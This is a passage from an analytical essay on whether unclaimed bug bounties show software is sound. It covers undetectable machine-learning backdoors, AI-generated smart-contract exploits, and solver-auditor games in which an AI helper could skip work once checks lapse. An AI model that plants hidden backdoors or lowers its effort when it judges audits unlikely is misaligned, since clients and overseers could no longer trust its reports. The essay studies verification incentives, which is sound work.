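His second reason is that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis or all tried the same things, and they may not be competent. For the payment library, ten independent searches would find an existing flaw 40% of the time, so an unclaimed reward would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to 13.0%. If all ten people ran the same search, they would find an existing flaw only 5% of the time, and an unclaimed reward would lower the chance only to 19.2%.

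Schechter's argument holds up somewhat better here because it doesn't depend on counting hours. It requires only that the people who could easily find a flaw look for one, which is his second premise. But the developer sees only that the reports have stopped, which would also happen if all those people were busy with something else.

Schneier also thinks prizes are too small for the work. At $125 an hour, $10,000 pays for two weeks, which he considered too little time even to dig through the code. He thought a prize starts to become interesting only at around $1 million. Schechter could accept this, since a small reward supports only a small lower bound on the cost of finding a flaw. But Schneier adds that somebody else may get there first or the company may refuse to pay, and these risks push the bound below the reward. A challenger who expects only a 50% chance of being paid for finding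 a flaw will treat a $20,000 reward as worth $10,000, so an unclaimed reward cannot rule out a flaw that costs $15,000 to find.

A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list the same month added a fourth objection, that people who can break a product may not say so, because they can earn far more by waiting until it ships and using what they know. Schneier had come close to this point with his example of a burglar who breaks into his house to win a $10,000 prize, looks around and decides to come back when there is something more valuable to take. The objection applies to Schechter's third premise, which only covers criminals who offer less than the reward. The resale argument does not answer it, because a buyer who has paid $100,000 for a flaw will not hand it in for $20,000.

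Schechter's argument therefore holds only if the terms cover every flaw the client cares about, capable people know about the reward and trust the client to pay, and the flaw is worth less to a thief than the reward. Under those conditions, an unclaimed reward suggests that nobody currently expects to find a flaw for less than R. A small internal tool might well meet these conditions, but a library that handles card payments probably fails the last one.

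Schechter and Schneier both approved of the prizes RSA offered for breaking its own cryptosystem, but they explained their value differently. Schechter thought that rewards of up to $200,000 had put a reassuring lower bound on the cost to break the system and had possibly helped it become a standard. According to Schneier, the contests worked because researchers were already interested in factoring large numbers, and the money only drew attention to their work. If Schneier is right, the same money offered for an obscure payment library would provide much less assurance.

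### When no search can succeed

Cryptographers can build a system for which P is practically zero. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns a model that does well on the bank's tests but contains a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can change a few details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to get it approved.

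Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The tampered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. A valid signature triggers the backdoor, and the model gives whatever answer the firm wants. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient search can find any input on which the tampered model and the original differ, even if the challenger can read the tampered model's code.

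Whether the reward stays unclaimed then depends on its terms. If the referee requires an input that triggers the backdoor, no challenger will ever supply one. But the first construction doesn't hide the signature check, so a challenger who inspects the model may notice it and could win if the referee accepts a suspicious mechanism as a counterexample. The same trick would work in ordinary software. If the payment library ran any command that carried the right signature, no challenger could demonstrate this to a referee program that counts only executed commands, although someone reading the source code might well spot the check.

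The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who inspects the network, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The firm follows the prescribed training recipe on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the recipe starts from. No efficient test can tell the resulting network from one trained without tampering, even with access to all the weights and training data. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For another, it assumes the same of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables. In both cases an unclaimed reward is practically as likely with a backdoor as without one, so a client's initial doubt of 20% stays at 20%.

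The attacker in these results trains the model or at least controls the randomness. A helper that only audits someone else's payment library has no such access, so the results matter more for a helper that writes the code or trains the model and then vouches for it. A weakness of the hidden version is that its key is added to the input, so anyone who sees one doctored input can learn to make others.

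Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on such backdoors in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If an attacker plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples, without touching the randomness or the weights directly, then the training process has learned the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender who can inspect the model and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the process and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But this is little help to a challenger in a silent round, who has no triggering examples to start from. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists.

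The claim that lattice problems are hard is itself an absence claim, since it means that no fast method of solving them exists. Cryptographers believe it largely because long efforts to find one have failed. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) wrote that new lattice results published by Anthropic in November do not weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. Her backdoor proof relies on unstructured lattices, so its assumption still stands.

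### SIKE's unbroken decade

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was based on SIDH, a 2011 protocol, and was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. In April 2021 Craig Costello, a member of the SIKE team, published *The Case for SIKE*, whose first argument is headed "A decade unscathed". He went through five older problems that cryptographers had relied on, including the factoring problem behind RSA. In each case somebody had found better attacks, or a weakness in a proposed example, within about ten years. SIKE's problem, by contrast, had come to look harder than its inventors first thought.

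This argument from silence has some force, because the comparison suggests that ten years of scrutiny usually turns something up. But the comparison works only if SIKE had received similar scrutiny. In the same paper, Costello guessed that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the problem behind SIKE's lattice-based rivals than the one behind SIKE. Finding nothing in ten years could mean that the problem was hard or that few people were equipped to attack it.

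Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two versions of SIKE with "toy" parameters, much smaller than those for real use. The terms avoided most of Schneier's complaints. Microsoft published the puzzles and the code that generated them, and anyone could check a solution against a published fingerprint. Winners had to explain their method and the computing resources they used.

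Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize within three months, using a classic search method and just under ten years of computing time on a single processor core. Microsoft learned little about full-size SIKE from this, because its team had chosen puzzles that known methods could plausibly solve. Eric Michael Cordian wrote in another reply to Schneier in 1998 that sponsors of this kind of prize want to sample what current tools can do, and have almost no interest in paying for new research that would destroy their own cipher.

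The $50,000 prize stayed unclaimed for 13 months. On July 22, 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru claimed it with an entirely different attack, which they describe in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. The timeline in their 2023 conference slides puts this 17 days after SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition. The attack exploits extra information that the two parties exchange in the protocol and relies on a theorem from 1997, fourteen years older than SIDH.

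Doge Protocol (2022) posted the first timings to a public cryptography forum on July 30, under the title *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The attack broke the smallest full-size version of SIKE in 62 minutes on one core. Castryck and Decru later cut this to about ten minutes, and solved the two prize puzzles in 55 and 85 seconds. Costello's lowest estimate for breaking the same version of SIKE had been about 2^117 steps. On their page, *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, SIKE's designers now warn that SIKE and SIDH "are insecure and should not be used".

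Reporting and refereeing worked in this case. The finders came forward and Microsoft paid. The weak factor was the chance that anybody would find the attack. A larger prize for a toy puzzle might not have raised that chance much, because finding the attack required noticing a connection to a little-used theorem. P cannot be inferred from one failure, since even a client who correctly calculates a remaining doubt of 2.4% will be wrong about one time in forty.

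Schechter's lower bound may have been correct throughout those 13 months, since anyone looking for the attack might well have had to spend more than $50,000 worth of expert time, with no assurance of success. Once the paper was public, breaking SIKE took a few minutes of computing. A lower bound on the cost to break therefore holds only until somebody thinks of a cheaper attack. Castryck and Decru stress that their attack has no obvious extension to related schemes that do not reveal the extra information, so the lack of reported attacks on those schemes is still some evidence that they are secure.

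### Weaknesses that had always existed

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards.

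The companies did not name the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell how many people had examined it or for how long. But cryptography that protects the internet has presumably had far more expert attention than any payment library. Instead of contests, Schneier recommended trusting systems that had survived years or decades of analysis by peers, but that kind of analysis evidently missed these weaknesses too.

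A single figure for P can hide the problem. Suppose the client's 20% consists of a 15% chance of a flaw that today's challengers know how to look for and a 5% chance of one that they would never find. Even if they search perfectly for the first kind, an unclaimed reward still leaves a 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9%, chance of a flaw. Adding challengers with the same skills cannot reduce this, but adding a new sort of challenger might. Public signs of one had appeared in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and had found a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

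The December case also matters for estimating how likely a finder is to report a flaw. The two companies told the US government first and kept their findings from the public. The first official notice was a December 2 advisory from the National Security Agency, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. It mentioned discoveries affecting some systems in current use, again without naming them. At the end of November, the companies and the government already knew about these weaknesses, but a search for published attacks would have missed them, and a public reward would probably have gone unclaimed. These finders had a responsible reason to keep quiet, but an outside observer could not have distinguished their silence from that of the anonymous breaker of 1998, who kept quiet for profit.

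The day before the joint statement, Goldwasser argued that confidence in cryptography must rest on withstanding rigorous scrutiny, "not on the absence of attacks". Scrutiny by one period's searchers cannot replace scrutiny by later ones. In the example, if a much stronger model comes out on day 91, the client's doubt about the payment library stays at 5.9% rather than returning to 20%, because the earlier challengers still ruled out the flaws they were able to find. But all of the remaining doubt concerns flaws that nobody in the round could have found and that the new model might find, whether a challenger or a thief is running it. The client has to open another round to learn anything about those flaws.

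## How reward size and search cost limit detection

A challenger has to spend $1,000 searching the payment library before she learns whether there is anything to find. She earns the reward only if a flaw exists, which has probability m, and if her search finds it, which then has probability q. Searching is worthwhile if her expected earnings cover the cost:

m × q × R ≥ c.

If a search costs a researcher $1,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that exists, she needs a reward of at least $20,000 to break even on average when she is certain there is a flaw. She needs $100,000 if she thinks there is a 20% chance of one, and $2 million if she thinks the chance is 1%. These figures assume that she has no rivals and trusts the client to pay. Otherwise, she would need a larger reward.

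The condition weakens Schechter's lower bound on the cost to break. He assumed that people search whenever they believe they can find a flaw for less than the reward. But if challengers put m at 20%, a $100,000 reward can go unclaimed even though a flaw exists and would cost only $20,000 on average to find. An unclaimed reward therefore supports a lower bound of about mR, not R, when challengers are unsure that a flaw exists.

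### A crowd of searchers

Rivals make searching less attractive because only one person gets the reward. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models a programme that anyone can join. It focuses mainly on flaws that the client plants, but the model also works without planted flaws. People decide whether to search without seeing what others do, and if several find the flaw, one of them is picked at random to get the reward.

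Suppose k people search on average. If there is a flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

P = 1 − exp(−qk).

The client expects to pay out mRP in total, which is mRP/k per searcher. People keep joining until this share has fallen to c, so the crowd settles at the k that solves

k = (mR/c)(1 − exp(−qk)).

Here c is the lowest search cost in the pool. When the pool is very large, only searchers with that cost take part, so other searchers' costs don't affect the result.

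The figures below are calculations from this model, not measurements. They use R = $100,000 and assume that finders report what they find and that the referee rules correctly.

| Chance of a flaw (m) | Expected searchers (k) | Detection probability (P) | Remaining doubt | Expected payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45 | 89% | 10% | $44,600 |
| 25% | 9 | 37% | 17% | $9,300 |
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 20% | $0 |

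Lowering m from 50% to 25% reduces the number of searchers by four fifths. At 20%, even a lone searcher would only break even, so nobody searches, and the lack of reports is no evidence about whether a flaw remains. The library that looked worst before the round looks best after it, because it was the only one that many people searched.

The model also shows what a given level of assurance costs. To cut the odds of a flaw tenfold, P has to be 90%. Then exp(−qk) = 0.1, which gives k = ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 searchers. The reward that attracts them is

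R = kc/(mP) = $46,050/(0.9m), or about $51,000/m.

The reward R is $102,000 at m = 50%, $256,000 at m = 20% and $5.1 million at m = 1%. The expected payout, mPR, equals kc, about $46,000, in every case because the client is less likely to have to pay the larger rewards. The client must still have the $5.1 million available, and challengers must believe that it would pay.

Hiring 46 testers at $1,000 each would also cost the client $46,000. In this model, a bounty is no cheaper than paying for the searches directly, because competition pushes the searchers' profits no lower than zero. Its advantage must come from something the model leaves out, such as the risk that hired testers take the fee without looking very hard.

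How much search the client should buy depends on what a flaw could cost. Suppose that finding the flaw would prevent a $1 million breach. Under Gersbach and colleagues' formula, the client should add searchers until the cost of one more equals the loss that searcher is expected to prevent. At m = 20%, this point is reached at P = 90%, so the best reward is $256,000. The best reward is $134,000 at m = 50% and about $611,000 at m = 5%. At m = 2% or less, even the first search costs at least as much as it is expected to save, so the client should offer no reward.

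### Weak points of the model

The model assumes that everybody knows m and agrees on it. Suppose the client has seen this helper skip files and puts m at 50%, while challengers have read the clean report and put it at 20%. A $100,000 reward then attracts nobody. The client, who expected 45 searchers, takes the silence to mean the chance of a flaw has dropped to 10%, when it is still 50%.

The model also treats the searches as independent. Schneier's objection about people who all try the same things applies here too, perhaps more strongly to challengers built on the same AI model.

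Another simplification is that every challenger spends either $1,000 or nothing. Real challengers can take a quick look first. If the first $100 of effort has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, then at m = 20% and R = $100,000 it brings an expected reward of $200, so people will spend it. The other $900 adds a 4% chance, worth only $800, so they stop after the first $100. The zero in the table is therefore too low, but the search is shallow, and a careful audit by the helper should already have caught whatever a quick look would find.

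Attitudes to risk also affect P. Whatever m is, each searcher in the model pays $1,000 for a 1% chance of $100,000. Many people would refuse that bet, which lowers P. A firm that runs AI searches on thousands of targets can average out its wins and losses, so the risk would matter much less to it.

At the other extreme, some people search for fun. Gersbach and colleagues note that if the lowest search cost were zero, a large enough crowd would almost certainly find the flaw, however small the reward. They consider a zero cost less plausible than a positive one, since even the best searchers have to work to find and report a flaw, and it seems especially implausible for a dull payment library.

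### What happened when Google raised its rewards

Google's experience gives some idea of how real researchers respond to larger rewards. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, where they had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive domains, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct vulnerabilities reported each month for the 18 months before the change and the six months from July onwards. They compared these counts with those from two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

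The monthly average rose 37%, from 35.4 to 48.3 bugs, compared with 11% in the comparison programmes. The evidence that the rewards caused this is weak. Wang and colleagues fitted separate trends before and after the change and estimated a jump of 10 bugs a month in July 2024, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8 to 28. The increase also disappeared when they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the total. Google launched a separate cloud programme that October, and the publicity may have brought in reports by itself. But a large grant in December drew top researchers away from the main programme, which could have hidden a real effect.

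If the rewards caused the whole rise, researchers responded only weakly. The average payment per bug rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. This gives an elasticity of about 0.2, meaning that doubling the payment goes with about 20% more bugs. The figure is rough because the average payment depends on which bugs people report as well as on the price list. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose 76% although the rewards on offer stayed about the same.

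The response looks much stronger for the most valuable bugs. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, an elasticity of 1.3. The estimated elasticity for Tier 0 bugs is 7.2, but it is based on small numbers and its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32. Tier 0 bugs also showed a statistically significant jump in July 2024, which Wang and colleagues consider the closest to causal evidence of their results on bug counts. However, bugs rated high or critical in severity had an elasticity of only 0.24, so the result depends on which bugs are counted as valuable.

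The crowd model predicts roughly this kind of split. Doubling the reward from $100,000 to $200,000 raises P from 37% to 89% when a search barely pays (m = 25%), but only from 89% to 99% when people already search heavily (m = 50%). Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that researchers may already be finding nearly all the easy bugs they can.

The model fits less well with who responded. In the model, a higher reward brings in more searchers, but the number of newcomers to Google's programme hardly changed. Veterans found more of the high-value bugs, apparently by shifting effort away from medium-value ones, and a small group of unusually productive newcomers arrived. Wang and colleagues distinguish professionals, who go where the rewards are higher, from people who come across a bug while using a Google product and would probably have reported it for less. They suspect that some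 of the productive newcomers came from other companies' programmes. If so, a higher reward for the payment library would mostly buy more hours from a few experts, who would then spend fewer hours on other software.

The study gives no value for P because nobody knows how many bugs in Google's products remained unfound. It also deliberately ends before AI bug-finding tools became popular in 2025.

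### Rewards that rise until somebody claims them

A client who doesn't know m or c cannot calculate the right reward, but can raise the offer until somebody accepts. Schechter proposed this for testing a product before its release. The reward starts low, grows until a tester reports a flaw and then drops back to the minimum. Ozment (2004) pointed out in *Bug Auctions* that this is a reverse Dutch auction. In an ordinary Dutch auction, the seller lowers a very high price until a buyer accepts. Here the client is the only buyer, and the price rises until a seller accepts. In Ozment's example, a reward that starts at $100 reaches $436 after two weeks without a report.

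For the payment library at m = 20%, somebody would start searching once the reward passed $100,000, and the client would not have to know the numbers behind that threshold. But if continued silence lowers everybody's estimate of m to 10%, the reward must pass $200,000 before anybody searches again.

A rising reward also tempts people who have already found a flaw to delay reporting it, which gives thieves more time to exploit it. Each day the finder waits, the reward grows, but she loses the whole reward if somebody else reports the flaw first. If the reward grows by $1,000 a day and the daily risk of being beaten is 1%, she does best to wait until it reaches $100,000, because after that she loses more on average by waiting another day than she gains. At a daily risk of 0.1%, she would wait until the reward reaches $1 million or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first.

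So only fear of competitors makes her report early. Eric Rescorla had argued in the same year that looking for vulnerabilities does little to reduce the harm from break-ins. He assumed that flaws turn up in random order. Ozment conceded that if this assumption is right, a finder need not worry that somebody else will find the same flaw, and a rising reward may be useless. But he thought it more likely that some flaws are easier to find than others, so that searchers tend to find the same ones. The tiny overlap that RAND measured over 90 days supports Rescorla's assumption for a round as short as the payment library's.

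Ozment was also concerned about getting testers to start, since they must first learn the product. They only have to do this once, and what they learn helps them find later flaws. He therefore suggested a high reward for the first few flaws, to build a pool of people who can then search with less effort. He also suggested that the company commit to a minimum duration or total payout, with a trusted third party holding the money. He warned that the company would have to pay for reports it used to get for free, and that a standing offer of, say, $20,000 could become expensive if a burst of reports followed the product's release.

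The auction also gives a client who wants assurance too little time at the top reward. If the reward reaches $256,000 only on day 89, someone who needs three weeks to search the library cannot respond to it unless she anticipated the increase. The client would do better to raise the reward to its maximum early and keep it there.

### What the flaw is worth to an attacker

A reward can cover the cost of searching and still be far less than a criminal would pay. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, though only for a narrow range of bugs. A flaw that lets a remote user run code on payment servers could well be one of them.

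*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models ethical researchers and criminals racing to find a severe flaw first. The company sets the reward, and both groups then decide how hard to search. To calculate the best reward, the company adds its loss from a breach to the criminal's gain, subtracts the value researchers get from recognition, and halves the result. It then deducts an amount that is larger when there are many competitors or a flaw is unlikely.

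If criminals and researchers have the same search costs, each extra dollar a criminal could make from a flaw raises the best reward by 50 cents, and each dollar's worth of recognition for the researcher lowers it by the same amount. If AI tools cut criminals' costs more than researchers' costs, each extra dollar of criminal gain raises the best reward by more than 50 cents. If the criminal's gain exceeds the value of the researcher's recognition by more than a certain amount, no reward worth offering gives researchers a chance of finding the flaw first.

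The best reward can be lower than the criminal's gain because nobody in this model chooses between reporting a flaw and exploiting it. An ethical researcher never considers selling the flaw, so the reward only has to make her search harder. Schechter instead considered finders who take the best offer, so the reward has to match what criminals would pay, less some allowance for the risk of prison.

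Outbidding criminals may not be enough either. Ozment points out that a tester can collect the reward and still sell the flaw, honestly telling the buyer that it has been reported but not yet repaired. He suggests withholding part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw before the repair is released. This deters resale only if the withheld amount is more than the tester would earn from the sale.

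The two models imply opposite changes to the reward when a library is probably sound. In the crowd model, the reward should rise as m falls, because otherwise nobody will search, until m is so low that searching is no longer worthwhile. In the main model of Gal-Or and colleagues, the reward should fall with m. The number of researchers is fixed in that model, so a higher reward only buys extra effort from people who are already looking, and that effort achieves less when there is probably nothing to find. Google, with its hundreds of regular participants, is closer to this second model. For an obscure payment library that nobody is looking at, the crowd model seems the better guide.

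### What an AI search costs

For most software, q, c and the value of a flaw are guesses. Researchers can measure them better for smart contracts, because the code is usually public, a program can test an attack on a copy of the blockchain, and the stolen tokens have a market price.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system in which a language model reads a contract, writes an attack, runs it on a copy of the blockchain and revises it, with up to five attempts. An attack counts as a success only if it makes a profit. Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59. The success rate may be inflated, because all but five of the attacks happened before o3's training cutoff and the models may have read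 about them.

An attacker does not know in advance which contracts have a flaw. Gervais and Zhou calculate that if one in a thousand does, scanning breaks even for an attacker when an exploit is worth $6,000, and for a defender when it is worth $60,000. The entry condition gives nearly the same figure for the attacker, since $3.59/(0.001 × 0.54) is about $6,600. The condition would produce this tenfold gap if defenders received a tenth of what a thief could take. On these figures, if an exploit is worth $30,000, a thief would expect to profit from scanning, while a defender seeking the reward would expect to lose money.

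Defenders also have to be quick. Gervais and Zhou compared A1's running times with how long past flaws went unexploited. An o3-pro run that started as soon as the flaw appeared had a 47% chance of producing a working exploit before the real attack. The chance fell to 27% if the run started a day late and 21% if it started a week late.

In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 in a simulator on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, and it found two that it could exploit. The whole scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. On average, each find cost $1,738 and yielded $1,847, a profit of $109. In terms of the entry condition, mq was 2 in 2,849, so a run was worth about $1.30 and cost $1.22. The scan would have lost money with one find instead of two, so it is thin evidence that such scans are profitable in general. Xiao and colleagues could find no way to contact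 the developer of one of the two contracts, and four days after GPT-5 found the flaw, somebody else used it to take about $1,000.

The costs have stayed low as the models have improved. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, made $57.4 million in simulated profits on 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. All the cases came from real attacks, so every contract was known to have a flaw. The result is evidence about q and the size of the loot, but not about how often a fresh contract would be worth attacking.

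A payment library is harder to search than a typical smart contract, so the figure of a few dollars per run does not apply to it. Still, suppose that AI cut the cost of a search from $1,000 to $10 and left q at 5%. The $100,000 reward would then attract searchers as long as m was above 0.2%, instead of 20%. At m = 20%, a reward of about $2,600 would cut the odds of a flaw tenfold, compared with $256,000 before. If the client left the reward at $100,000, the model would predict 2,000 searches, and P would be practically 100% if they were independent. Their independence is very doubtful, because most of them would presumably run on a handful of AI models.

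Thieves would save as much from lower search costs as bounty hunters would, and they don't have to wait for a client to post a reward. Xiao and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same money as six months earlier.

### Rewards on offer in 2026

OpenAI raised its bug bounties in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one earns up to $100,000, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. The $100,000 maximum was already in place before this change. The maximum before that was $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also launched a separate bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security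 flaws. It pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn.

For the payment library, with searches that cost $1,000 and have a 5% chance of success, rewards of these sizes would achieve the following in the crowd model:

| Reward | m above which anyone searches | m at which silence cuts the odds of a flaw tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $7,500 | nobody searches at any m | not possible |
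| $30,000 | 67% | not possible |
| $100,000 | 20% | 51% |
| $172,000 | 12% | 30% |

A $7,500 reward would attract no challengers even if the flaw certainly existed, because a search would then be worth only $375. None of these rewards would get the library searched if challengers thought it 95% likely to be sound. In that case, a single search would need a reward of $400,000, and cutting the odds of a flaw tenfold would take about $1 million, the sum at which Schneier thought a prize starts to become interesting.

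## Why believed claims go unchecked, and planted flaws as a remedy

A clean report from a trusted helper is the one that challengers have least reason to test. The problem builds up in steps:

1. A challenger earns money only if the library has a flaw.
2. A helper with a record of careful work leaves few flaws, so challengers think m is low.
3. When m is low enough, a search costs more than it earns on average, so nobody searches.
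4. If nobody searches, the helper loses nothing by skipping files.

With a $100,000 reward, people search the payment library only if they think the chance of a flaw, m, is above 20%. A helper that knows this could let its work get worse until one library in five has a flaw, and still nobody would search.

### The verifier's dilemma

Researchers who study blockchains call this problem the verifier's dilemma. On a blockchain, many computers keep copies of the same ledger, and each is supposed to check what the others add. Computers called miners compete for payment by extending the ledger, so a miner that stops to check falls behind. Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two colleagues described the problem in 2015. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame it for a split in Bitcoin's ledger in July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network.

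*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves a general version. It assumes that a verifier reports only pass or fail, that honest work always passes and that checking costs something. Then no scheme of rewards and penalties has an equilibrium in which the worker and the verifier are both certain to act honestly. If the worker is always honest, a verifier who reports a pass without checking is always right and saves the cost of checking. But if verifiers don't check, the worker can cheat. Penalties can make cheating rarer but cannot end it, because once cheating is rare enough, a fixed reward for catching it no longer covers the cost of checking.

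Checking can slacken well before that point. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports experiments in which verifiers could gain by checking less than the rules required, even though a substantial fraction of workers were dishonest.

### A game between a solver and an auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse how honest a solver will be if it and its auditor both respond to their incentives. The solver either works honestly or misbehaves, and the auditor decides whether to audit it. In the payment-library example, the helper is the solver and a challenger is the auditor.

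The solver receives a reward unless an audit catches it misbehaving, in which case it is punished. It also gains from misbehaving, for example by saving the effort of reading files. Every audit reduces the auditor's payoff. The auditor then receives a catch reward if the solver misbehaved or a false-alarm penalty if the solver was honest.

Neither side can settle on one course of action. If the solver is always honest, the auditor stops auditing, and then the solver does better by misbehaving. If the solver always misbehaves, the auditor always audits, and then honesty pays better. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side varies its behaviour at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

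honesty rate = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward − punishment)

With a catch reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and a false-alarm penalty of 2, the solver is honest 9/12, or 75%, of the time. An audit then earns 10 a quarter of the time, loses 2 the rest of the time and always costs 1, so on average it breaks even. A catch reward of 100 increases honesty to 99/102, or 97%, but no finite reward can bring it to 100%.

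The same formula gives the 20% threshold for the payment library. If a flaw exists, a search that costs $1,000 has a 5% chance of winning $100,000, so its expected payout is $5,000. With no false-alarm penalty, the honesty rate is 4,000/5,000, or 80%. If misbehaviour always leaves a flaw and honest work never does, m is 20%.

The punishment doesn't appear in the formula for honesty. The table shows what happens when the solver gains 1 by misbehaving:

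| Catch reward | Reward minus punishment | Honesty rate | Audit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| 100 | 4 | 97% | 25% |

A harsher punishment at first makes the solver more honest. Audits then catch less misbehavior and lose money, so the auditor runs fewer of them until the solver misbehaves a quarter of the time, as before. By this logic, a larger stake behind the helper's claim could drive challengers away instead of improving the audit.

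Earlier work on inspections calls this the paradox of penalties. People seem to behave only partly as it predicts. According to Agarwal and colleagues, inspectors in laboratory experiments inspected less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to them more than the equilibrium predicts.

The two sides may also fail to reach the equilibrium. In the first case, if honesty is 90%, an audit loses 1.8 on average, so the auditor does fewer of them and honesty falls. At 50% honesty, an audit earns 3 on average, so the auditor does more and honesty rises. Two AI models that learn in small steps can circle the equilibrium in this way without settling, and training may be unable to produce the required behaviour at all. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend changing the rewards during training, before the models adapt to them. They hope this will keep the solver honest with few audits,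 even though that combination is not an equilibrium.

### Training two models against each other

The experiment used two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program for each problem or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test that the program should fail if it had a bug, or declined. In each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently given good results on problems kept out of training.

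Of the three baselines, one used a fixed table of zeros and ones, another used a more detailed fixed table, and the third trained the solver alone for the same total number of steps.

Agarwal and colleagues call a wrong program a hallucination and measure the hallucination rate as a share of all the solver's responses, including those in which it declined. With the controller, this rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The baselines ended between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the controller's rate was 52% lower than the best of them. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the rate with the controller was 56.8%, which is 32% lower than the zeros-and-ones baseline's 84.0%.

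The solver achieved much of this by declining more often, and it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the zeros-and-ones baseline. But it mostly declined problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99% of its programs failed, compared with 85% when they forced it to answer every problem. A client who relies on clean reports might well accept this trade, since it is more useful to hear that the helper could not check a file than to get a false assurance.

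The evidence is preliminary because it comes from only one training run per method on a small model. The experiment also relied on tests that could determine whether a program was correct, and no such test exists for the claim that a library has no flaws left.

In the baseline with the fixed detailed table, the auditor was declining 99.7% of the time by round 46. This seems to show the verifier's dilemma, and Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved, so auditing was no longer worthwhile. But the auditor may have stopped because tests were risky for it, not because bugs were rare. Nearly 60% of all the solver's responses to the held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end. The table also deducted 1 from the auditor's reward for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test, but nothing for declining when the program was wrong.

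They also propose, but don't test, having a judge review a random sample of the answers the auditor lets through. No judge can tell whether the payment library's clean report is true, but the client knows about any flaw it planted itself. The economist David Rahman showed in 2012 that occasionally testing a monitor with deliberate violations can keep the monitor honest.

### Truebit's forced errors

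Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit around this idea. It lets Ethereum users pay a solver to run a computation that would be too expensive on the blockchain itself. The designers rejected paying verifiers for each check, because a verifier could take the money without checking anything. They also rejected a plain bug bounty, because it attracts only people who think there may be a bug. Truebit instead offers a bounty and deliberately plants bugs for verifiers to find.

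The solver has to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks, and a verifier who catches it wins a jackpot. If a check costs $1, a lone verifier needs an average jackpot of $1,000 to cover the thousand checks it takes to find one forced error. Since the jackpots pay for the checking, rewards for real errors can be modest.

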